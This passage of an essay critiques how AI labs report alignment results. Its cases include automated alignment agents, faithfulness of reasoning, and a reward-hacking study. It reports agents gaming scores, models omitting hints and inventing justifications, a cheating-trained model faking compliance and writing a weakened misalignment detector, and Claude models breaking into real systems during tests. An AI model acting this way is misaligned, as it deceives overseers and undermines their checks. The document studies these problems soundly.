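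If the technical report is right, the post is unfair to the agents, because their best method was never tested in production. The null result is then weaker evidence against the 0.97, although nobody has shown that the best method works in production. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated the mistake by attributing the report's 0.5 points to the post's "best method".

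The two accounts also differ in how they describe the methods tested for transfer. Anthropic calls them the two highest-performing methods, while Wen and colleagues call them "representative" and identify only the first as the best.

### The news post was more candid than the summary

Wen and colleagues write in the short summary that opens the technical report that "These agents outperform human researchers" and that automating this kind of research is already practical. The summary and introduction omit the production trial, which appears only in a later section. The introduction does mention that the agents gamed the score.

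The version for a general audience is, unusually, the more careful one. Anthropic gives the production trial its own paragraph right after the transfer scores, but leaves out the 0.5-point figure. It also warns against concluding that the best models can now do alignment research in general, because the team chose a problem with a single objective measure of success and most alignment problems have none. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues address those other problems in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that automated research on tasks people struggle to check could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

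The production trial failed even though it was on a problem a computer can score. The trial is therefore relevant to the summary's claim, even if "this kind of research" limits that claim to such problems. A sentence about the trial would have been more informative than the comparison with humans.

### Ten failures and a stricter score

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each method had to train a small open model in about 30 minutes, without using Claude or any stronger model as a teacher.

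A method's score was the share it closed of the "safety gap" between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the shares with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n shares). If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the median is 80% and the ordinary average 55%, but the geometric mean is only 32%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its score is zero. The geometric mean therefore guards against hidden failures much better than the median used in OpenAI's 2023 study.

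The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The paper's opening figure and the companion post both use deception as their main example, and deception had the second-best result of the ten, at 82%.

### How far the August gains carried over

Models trained with the agents' leading methods did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten failures. The selected methods also helped models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models were also safer in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns.

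The safety gain depended on the failure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a retitled version of the paper, gives audit scores for two of the failures in an appendix. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. We calculated the percentages in the last column.

| Failure | Gap closed on benchmarks | Audit score, untrained | Audit score, best method | Gap closed in audit |
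|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | about 28% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | about 86% |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page. The audit judge scores the worst behaviour anywhere in a conversation, so the audit and benchmark percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the gain on deception looks much smaller in open-ended conversation than on the benchmarks. The winning method for deception also did no better in the audit than a mid-ranked one.

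In April, Anthropic suggested that agents should test their ideas on several datasets during the search, and the August results support that advice. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two benchmarks they had not seen. In a larger version of the experiment, on jailbreaks, gains on the chosen benchmark again barely affected the others. These results make it more plausible that searching on one chat dataset partly caused the April null result, although the change of model could also have caused it.

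The researchers also had to stop agents from making a model seem safer by having it refuse more requests. In a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring method scored 48 points but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed every check scored 22, so without the refusal check the team could have reported more than double the gain.

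Another side effect got past the capability check. Anthropic's companion post says that Claude's fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. With only 200 questions, the check could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop was statistically significant, but if rises and drops were equally likely and the tests were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand tries. The tests are not fully independent, because they share questions and some models. Chen and colleagues rightly say that the check "rules out a collapse" but does not certify that capability is unchanged, so the post claims more than the check can support.

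### Choosing the humans to beat

For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea to design a training method. The team then implemented 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, and scored each across three training runs. The participants could not see how their ideas performed and try again, whereas the agents tested roughly 150 methods for each failure and learned from the scores.

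On deception, this produced several comparisons with very different results:

| Claude's result | Human result | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the best methods from several searches: 85% | Average of six proposals: 20% | Claude closes over four times as much of the gap |
| Best method from one search: 82% | Best proposal, apparently 68% | Claude is about 20% better |
| Best method in the first 9.7 hours | Best proposal | The human idea is still ahead |

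Anthropic gives the first two comparisons in its post. The text with one chart reads as though human researchers as a group closed 20% of the gap, but Anthropic explains in a longer caption that this is an average of six proposals. The 68% comes from a figure in the paper, where human ideas on deception are labeled 51% and 68%. Anthropic presumably means the 68% in its post, because 82 is about 20% more than 68.

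The comparison of 85% with 20% is the least fair, because it sets Claude's winning methods against every human idea, including the failures. Two ideas at 51% and 68% and four at zero would average 20%, so most of the gap could be due to proposals that failed outright, though other combinations would give the same average. An untested idea can easily score zero, since it only has to make no progress on one benchmark. It would be fairer to compare the human average with the average of all the methods Claude tried, or of the first one from each agent.

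Even the comparison between the two best methods favours Claude, because choosing the highest of 150 noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. If all 150 methods really closed 50% of the gap, but random error typically shifted each measurement by 5 points, the highest score would be about 63%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the paper. They also write, as Anthropic does in the post, that they do not consider the contest with humans a direct comparison because the humans could not iterate.

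The two deception methods were also closely related. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked neutrally, and they differed mainly in their refinements. This suggests that much of Claude's advantage on deception came from being able to test and adjust its method.

On other failures, Claude's lead was larger. The best human idea for jailbreaks closed 10% of the gap, against Claude's 67%, and all nine human ideas for social bias and reward hacking scored zero. Claude cost about $4 an hour per agent, excluding training, while the people received $150 an hour. Running five agents until they overtook the best human idea on deception would have cost about $200. This result is useful for a lab with good benchmarks and spare computers, even if it is weak evidence about who is the better researcher.

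People in the April study could iterate but only tuned older methods, while those in the August study could propose new methods but not iterate. Neither study included people who could do both, as researchers normally do.

The abstract also claims that current agents "may not need guidance from experienced researchers". The evidence is that 30 searches starting from a human idea did about as well as 30 without one. But agents in both groups first read a survey of published methods, and on sycophancy 98% of their proposals used one published technique. Chen and colleagues note that the experiment tests only whether it helps for a human to set the starting direction, not whether human ideas help, a distinction the abstract leaves out.

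### Aligning a production model

The August study also returned to a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which was somewhat more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8.

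This result does not overturn the April null result. In April, the researchers moved a method from small models to a large one, but this time the agent searched on the large model directly, so the result doesn't test whether a method transfers. The agent also chose its best dataset using the same Petri audit that produced the 65%, whereas the main August experiments held Petri out for the final test.

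The winning dataset contained about 2,400 examples. Chen and colleagues compare this with two published training pipelines for other models, which used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million preference comparisons. Anthropic makes a more striking comparison in its post, calling the dataset "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure". If this counts training examples, the production procedure uses more than 30 million. But production training has to prepare a model for far more than the ten failures measured by one audit, and it still scored higher than the winning dataset. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, and Anthropic states similar limits in a later section of its post.

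Neither result shows whether the gains would last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In OpenAI's anti-scheming study, further training on coding slightly reduced the gain. The 65% score comes from an early checkpoint, so later training could change it. The paper and the post both disclose this limitation.

### The wording of the two studies

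| Question | April summary | April news post | August abstract (retitled version) | August post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weak-to-strong training, no models named | Two Qwen models, three kinds of task | Ten failures with existing benchmarks | Ten failures with existing benchmarks |
| Failure named | No | Null result in production, harm on code | Only that capability is "largely" preserved | Not the fall in instruction-following |
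| Failure quantified | No | 0.47 on code, no figure for production | No | 65% against 72% in production |
| Direction of the caveat | Not given | Methods may not work elsewhere | Not given | Humans could not iterate |
| Fair comparison | "Human researchers", conditions not given | Time on both sides, unequal freedom not discussed | "One-shot" human methods | Best against average, then best against best |

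Chen and colleagues seem to have made their claims more careful with each version of the August paper. The abstract of the PDF on Anthropic's site describes the methods as "preserving general capability", and the web version adds "largely". The retitled version keeps that word and also describes the human methods as "one-shot", meaning that the people had only one attempt. The new title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures, which excludes rare or newly discovered failures that have no benchmark.

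## Lab papers that state the failure in the title or abstract

The remedy papers described so far mostly led with what improved. Three publications from 2025, one from Google DeepMind and two from Anthropic, put bad news in the title. Only the Google DeepMind publication is mainly about the failure of a method its authors had hoped would work.

### A research tool that lost to a simpler one

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, that a human reader can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites this list as a mix of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or "latent", matches a concept people recognise, such as danger or profanity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs, but nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents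 against.

The team therefore tried SAEs on a practical ("downstream") task where an ordinary method could compete. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the outcome in a forum post titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The task was to detect prompts from users who want help doing harm, even when a jailbreak disguises the request. Two kinds of detector read the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models:

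- A linear probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means "harmful".
- A k-sparse SAE probe does the same with only k of the SAE's latents, so a person can inspect what it relies on.

The researchers expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few real concepts should be less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some harmless test prompts looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous text.

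On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with a single latent could not fit the training prompts. Probes with more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

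SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data. An early detector relied on a latent for question marks, which showed them that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this flaw before the final comparison. They point out that this biased the comparison against SAEs, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned the same spurious pattern. They also note that other researchers had found such flaws without SAEs.

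The title and summary are blunter than those of any remedy paper discussed so far. Both state the failure and the team's decision to work on other things, and the summary also names the method that did better. But the summary gives no figure for the gap, and the post shows most of the SAE scores only in charts. The title is also broader than the experiment, since the team measured one task and relied on other groups for the rest. The introduction calls the SAE probes "distinctly worse" on unfamiliar prompts, while the results section says that probes with five or more latents largely close the gap but doesn't make clear on which prompts.

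Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that even a perfect SAE might have lost this comparison. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether detectors work better when they depend on a few readable concepts, so the result counts against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. One of the authors replied that the change of direction was also based on other failed applications, known defects of SAEs and a lack of convincing successes. The post calls the probing results "not enough to pivot on their own". Someone who reads only the title would probably think the experiment influenced the decision more than it did.

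Other work mostly supports the pessimism. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel conference paper, reports in its abstract that adding SAEs to combinations of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features, and three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be weak at working with known concepts but strong at finding unknown ones. DeepMind's experience with the question marks fits that distinction.

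### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Developers can check a model's chain of thought for signs of deception, but only if the model writes down what actually influenced its answer. Researchers call such reasoning "faithful". Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), the companion post to a paper of April 2025, describes a simple test:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question.
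2. They ask it again with a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata.
3. If the model used the hint, they check whether its chain of thought mentions it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. For a more worrying group of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The unfaithful explanations were substantially longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving the hint out to save space.

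Anthropic then tried to increase disclosure by training a model on harder problems, guessing that this would make it rely more on its written reasoning. The researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and coding, rewarding only correct results. Faithfulness rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

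A less careful lab could have made the 63% relative gain its headline. If the relative gains are measured from the start of training to the plateaus, and Anthropic lists both pairs of figures in the same order, then faithfulness started at about 17% and 14%, and training added about 11 and 6 percentage points. The model would still have hidden most of its use of hints. Anthropic gives the plateaus right after the relative gains, and The Decoder included both plateau figures in its news report.

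In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. They often invented a justification for the wrong answer instead. The Decoder reported the 2% figure as a general rate, though it applied only to most of the scenarios.

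The post's title understates the result, since it says "don't always" of models that usually don't. The conclusion goes too far the other way when it claims that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". The experiment measured omission, but "hide" suggests a purpose. Computing stated that purpose outright in its headline, *AI models are hiding their reasoning on purpose*. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of scheming research from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that researchers dispute whether a chain of thought shows what a model "thinks" at all. If it doesn't, a chain of thought that omits the hint is poor evidence of concealment.

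Anthropic says its main caveat could make the result too pessimistic. The questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning, and on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing what it is doing. But the post also reports that faithfulness was lower on harder questions, which weakens this hope.

The post doesn't include a comparison with ordinary models that don't reason at length. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although it used only one type of hint. "Worse than we need, but better than before" may therefore be the fairer summary. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability", because a model can appear faithful and still omit the factor a monitor most needs to know about.

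### Cheating that spread beyond coding

The third study, "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL", appeared on 21 November 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Emergent misalignment means that training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* counts 21 authors, from Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research.

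The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals and to fake compliance with safety rules. When they asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

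After ordinary safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming work. This is more dangerous than a plain failure, because a developer who tested only conversations would conclude that the training had worked.

"Inoculation prompting", which means stating in the training prompt that cheating is allowed, did reduce the misalignment. The model still cheats, but it is less likely to associate cheating with malice. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made the misalignment worse. Anthropic says it already uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to catch.

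Independent researchers have measured both the failed remedy and the successful one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt asked for the same answers in the form of computer code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations also behaved well on standard tests but badly when code was involved.

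Dubiński and colleagues found a similar weakness in inoculation prompting. The method removed misalignment on standard tests, but prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could bring it back, even ones with the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples with reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method. These were small fine-tuning experiments, so they don't show that Claude has the problem.

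Attempts to replicate the benefit of inoculation prompting have also had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. With inoculation prompts, the models that cheated ended up about as well aligned as models that never learned to cheat. They also cite another replication that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. The claim that inoculation prompting works therefore needs a caveat about scope as much as the claim about safety training did.

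### The check applied

The table applies the five-question check to what readers see first in the two posts and to The Decoder's account of the third study.

| Question | SAE post, title and summary | Faithfulness post, title and opening | Reward-hacking study in The Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One task, no model named | Reasoning models in general | One model, programming environments |
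| Failure named | Yes, SAEs did worse than linear probes | Yes, "negative results" on faithfulness, but not the training plateau | Yes, aligned in chat and misaligned in programming |
| Failure quantified | No | No, figures come later | No |
| Direction of the caveat | Not given, explained in the introduction | Not given, explained in the conclusions | Not given, though hints probably made cheating more common |
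| Fair comparison | Yes, a strong and simple alternative | None with ordinary models | Prompts that allow cheating against prompts that forbid it |

Labs evidently find it easier to name a failure than to quantify it. Still, the seven-word phrase "aligned in chat and misaligned in programming" shows readers where the method stops working, which the weak-to-strong abstract did not do for reward modelling.

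### Reporting a danger and reporting a failed remedy

Labs may lead with bad news less out of candour than it seems. A finding that models are dangerous is striking and draws attention to the people who publish it, while a finding that the lab's own remedy failed mostly disappoints people.

The coverage of the reward-hacking study supports this. Futurism built its story around a co-author's remark to *Time* that the model was "quite evil in all these different ways". CyberScoop describes the deception and sabotage at length but leaves out the failed safety training, which matters more to anyone who relies on such training. Summerfield and colleagues see a parallel with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers could become famous by confirming an exciting hypothesis and read too much into anecdotes.

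Experimental evidence also suggests that negative wording attracts readers, though the effect is small. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed trials in which Upworthy showed people different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, from an average of 1.39% to about 1.42%. Upworthy specialised in viral stories, so its readers may differ from those of a research blog.

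The objection has limits, because a danger found in a lab's own model can cost it customers. "Claude breaks bad" is not a headline a sales department would choose. But the distinction does separate the three studies:

- **The SAE post reports a failed method.** The team had released its own collection of SAEs, and now told colleagues that the field had probably invested too much in them. Parallel negative results made this easier to admit, and SAEs were a research tool, not a safeguard on which users depended.
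- **The faithfulness post mainly reports a danger.** The failed remedy, reinforcement learning that levelled off, is in the middle of the post and not in the title or opening.
- **The reward-hacking study has a danger in its title and a failed remedy in its results.** The remedy that failed was a standard method, and its failure made the case for inoculation prompting, which Anthropic could present as a success.

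So only the SAE post has the more serious kind of failure in its title. Jose and Stastny, who worked at or with Redwood Research, provide an even clearer example. They tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model's answers appeared to reflect this view, even under adversarial questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents. The training had made misalignment worse, and the paper's subtitle says that it "does not inoculate".

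Anthropic has since admitted a more serious failure, though not in a title. In the introduction to its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, it wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It also withdrew a claim from July that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. That claim had relied on Claude's written reasoning, although Anthropic had published evidence nearly sixteen months earlier that such reasoning is often unfaithful. Three of the incidents were already public, and the evaluator METR was about to investigate all four, so keeping quiet about the failed audit would have been risky.

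### What three examples can show

These cases show that a lab can state a failure in a title and still have the work well received. In the same LessWrong discussion as Marks, a moderator selected the SAE post for wider promotion partly because it reported negative results. Its authors had not thought the material suited a paper, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* appeared at a major conference with a similar message.

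These examples can't show how often labs do this, because each was chosen for its negative title. A fair estimate would need a list of every remedy a lab tried, since a count of published papers would miss failures that didn't get past internal review.

There is some evidence of such filtering at DeepMind itself. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* relays a report in which seven current and former researchers described tougher vetting of publications. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share papers that rivals could exploit or that made Gemini, its main commercial model, look bad. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research. The SAE post used the open Gemma model and compared two research methods, so it probably raised neither concern. Its publication is therefore weak evidence that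 DeepMind would be as frank about a safeguard that failed in Gemini.

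## How often abstracts overstate and what readers take away

The cases described so far show how a mixed result can become a misleading headline claim, but they weren't chosen at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would need to select papers by a fixed rule and compare each paper's claims with its results. No one appears to have published such an audit of alignment papers from frontier labs. The closest evidence comes from medical trials, machine-learning conferences and studies that test AI models on professional tasks.

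### Trials with a negative main result

Overstatement is unusually easy to recognise in clinical trials, because an abstract counts as spin if it presents a treatment as effective despite a nonsignificant primary outcome.

Boutron and colleagues (2010) used this test in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*. They went through 616 trial reports from December 2006, found 72 that qualified, and looked for spin in each part of those 72.

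| Part of the report | Share with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 18% |
| Abstract, results | 38% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 58% |
| Main text, results | 29% |
| Main text, discussion | 43% |
| Main text, conclusions | 50% |

Spin appeared most often in the abstract's conclusions, in 42 of the 72 reports. The main text was only somewhat better, with spin in the conclusions of 36 reports.

The 58% figure does not apply to medical trials in general, because the audit covered only trials whose authors had a disappointing result to explain. Alignment researchers who report a partial success are in a somewhat similar position, but they have rarely committed to a primary outcome, so an auditor would find spin much harder to prove.

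### Claims stronger than their evidence

Without a primary outcome, an auditor has to judge how strong a claim is and how much evidence supports it. This takes a lot of expert time, and language models have done most of the work in recent audits.

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, studied 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. A panel of eight language models did the scoring:

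1. The models pick out the sentences in each abstract and introduction that state the authors' own findings or contributions. This produced 10,641 claims.
2. They search the body of the paper for text, figures and tables that support each claim.
3. They score each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then again with each peer review in view.

The score is meant to depend on a claim's wording, not on whether the claim is false. James and colleagues checked this by rewriting one claim from a published paper several times while keeping the evidence the same. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof, while one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

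To check the automatic scores, two people with PhD-level training each rated 30 claims. Their agreement with the scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is respectable for such a subjective task, but 30 claims is a small sample for validating 10,641 scores. The panel could also mark a sound claim as overstated because it missed the supporting passage.

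Another weakness is that James and colleagues, to reduce noise, kept only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score. This leaves out papers that divided reviewers, where arguments about overclaiming seem especially likely. The paper's text also gives no overall rate of overstatement. RIGOURATE is therefore better evidence that software can detect overstatement than that overstatement is common.

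The abstract may also make stronger claims than the rest of the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used one of OpenAI's open models to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each section of 14,149 articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, claims were weakest in the discussion and stronger in the abstract and conclusions. In the social science and humanities journals, claims were about equally strong across sections.

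This study used one model and one publisher, MDPI, and no people checked the ratings. Thelwall argues that human ratings would be irrelevant because the question was how a language model would read the articles. That is fair, but it limits what the study shows about human readers. The model's input also identified the section being rated, which may have biased the ratings toward finding abstracts confident. An abstract that makes stronger claims than the discussion is not necessarily overstated, since the discussion could understate the findings.

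### Conclusions broader than the experiment

A claim can also be too broad, as when someone tests one chatbot and draws a conclusion about "AI". Gringras and Salahshoor estimated how often this happens in *Frontier Lag* (2026), a preprint posted in May and revised in September. They searched a large catalogue of research for papers published since 2022 and used a language model to select 18,574 that tested named language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They used the same model to record whether each abstract's conclusion was about the tested models or about AI in general.

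The two authors also coded a sample by hand. In the 231 papers with a settled human label, 53.2% of abstracts generalised to AI as a class. The authors then used these labels to correct for the language model's mistakes and estimated a rate of 52.5% (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds that an abstract generalised in this way rose by 23% with each year of publication, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 55% in a year.

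The coders knew what their study was about, and when they disagreed, a language model proposed the answer under one coder's direction. The search probably missed around 40% of the relevant papers published since 2023. A finding about one model may well hold for others, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any experiments, so they don't know how many of the general conclusions are wrong.

Overgeneralising can also make AI look less capable than it is. In the median paper, even the best model tested was well behind the strongest one available at the time. If an abstract reports that AI fails at diagnosis based on tests of an old, cheap model, it generalises too far and understates what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor had expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but they found no clear difference, so the overgeneralising looks more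 like a writing habit than an effort to promote or discredit AI.

Claims to be the best are another kind of broad conclusion. At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of abstracts mention the "state of the art". Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, compared the top 20 models, in pairs, on each of ten public leaderboards. In each pair, the model with the better average had to pass three tests:

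- It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its average lead is more than 0.2 times the task-to-task variation in that lead.
- It stays ahead after the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

Suppose a model beats its rival by 20 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of four others. Its average is 3.2 points higher, so it passes the test on the size of the lead. But it wins on only 20% of the tasks, and removing the task it won would put it behind. Oh found that the leader failed at least one test in more than half of the comparisons, even when any one threshold was relaxed.

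The median in the weak-to-strong study has the same problem, because a single number doesn't show which tasks went badly. However, Oh's figure covers every pair of top models on a leaderboard, including many that researchers would not have compared in a paper, so it doesn't measure how often abstracts make false claims.

### Nobody has audited the labs' alignment abstracts

These audits provide little evidence about alignment research at frontier labs. Gringras and Salahshoor excluded papers that test only in-house or unreleased models, which leaves out much of the labs' work. James and colleagues did not select for alignment papers, and the journals Thelwall studied have no particular connection with alignment.

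The closest attempt to measure how often abstracts overstate is by Navaie (2026). In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine contained a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. Navaie was the only coder, and with just ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28% and the share discussing limitations as low as 60%. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

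Navaie also scored eight alignment papers in more detail, including Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, so some work from frontier labs is covered. But the eight were not a random sample, and Navaie scored them on research practice, such as whether a paper has clear measures and suitable baselines, without comparing their abstracts with their results.

If nearly every alignment paper discusses its limitations somewhere, as Navaie's pilot suggests, the labs' main problem is more likely to be caveats left out of the abstract than caveats missing altogether. OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, for example, reports its poor reward modelling results in the body but not in the abstract.

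The percentages from other fields can't be applied to alignment research, because the 58% and the 52.5% measure different faults in papers written under different conditions. The evidence suggests only that overstatement was common in both places where auditors estimated a rate, so it would be surprising if labs with a commercial interest in their results were free of it. Overstatement could be rarer in alignment, where many readers are sceptical specialists, or more common, because authors can choose which measure to emphasise after seeing the results.

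An audit would not be especially difficult, because most of the labs' papers and posts are public and two coders could apply the five-question check to each. A random sample of 100 papers would be enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. Accounting for studies that labs never published would be harder.

### What spin does to human readers

An overstated abstract would matter less if readers discounted it. Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested whether they do in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*. They took abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians, many of whom had run or published trials, to read one version of one abstract.

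Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be anything from trivial to fairly important. They also rated the trial as less rigorous, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong and were influenced anyway. They were more interested in reading the full article too, which may give authors a reason to keep using spin.

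The experiment measured opinions about a single abstract, not decisions about patients, and AI researchers, journalists and officials might react differently from cancer doctors. But random assignment makes it much better evidence of cause and effect than any audit, and the readers had more training than most.

Readers may also understand the same sentence differently. *Generics in science communication* (2026) examines "generics", statements about a whole category with no "some" or "most", such as "statins reduce heart attacks". Laypeople judged such statements more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and language models rated them higher still. "These agents outperform human researchers", from the summary of Anthropic's April 2026 study, has the same form. A specialist may assume it applies only to the task studied, while a policy adviser or a chatbot may read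 it more broadly.

### Exaggeration and caveats in press releases

Companion posts serve many of the same purposes for AI labs as press releases do for universities, and researchers have studied press releases closely. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and the resulting news, looking for three kinds of exaggeration.

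| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, if the release exaggerated | News with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists evidently added some exaggeration, but it was much more common in news stories when the press release already contained it. The study by Sumner and colleagues was observational, so the table does not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may be prone to exaggerate the same findings. The researchers also measured exaggeration against the journal article, so they did not count any in the article itself.

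*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on 312 press releases from nine press offices. The researchers randomly chose some releases for more accurate headlines and claims, some for an explicit caveat about cause and effect, and some for both. The offices did not always accept the changes, which weakened the randomised comparison. Caveats appeared in 15% of news stories where the researchers had proposed one and in 10% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When stories were grouped by whether the release actually sent out contained the caveat, the figures were 20% and zero. That comparison is no longer random, but journalists seem unlikely to add a caveat that the release did not include.

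In health news, press releases with caveats or more careful claims showed no sign of getting less coverage, which undermines the usual excuse for leaving caveats out. But even when a press release included a caveat, four in five news stories omitted it. This suggests that news coverage of a paper may often omit a caveat that appears in its companion post.

### When the reader is a language model

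Many people now learn about research through a chatbot, which may have seen only the abstract. The 2025 study of ten older models, mentioned at the start, covered about 4,900 summaries. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that the study found the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise.

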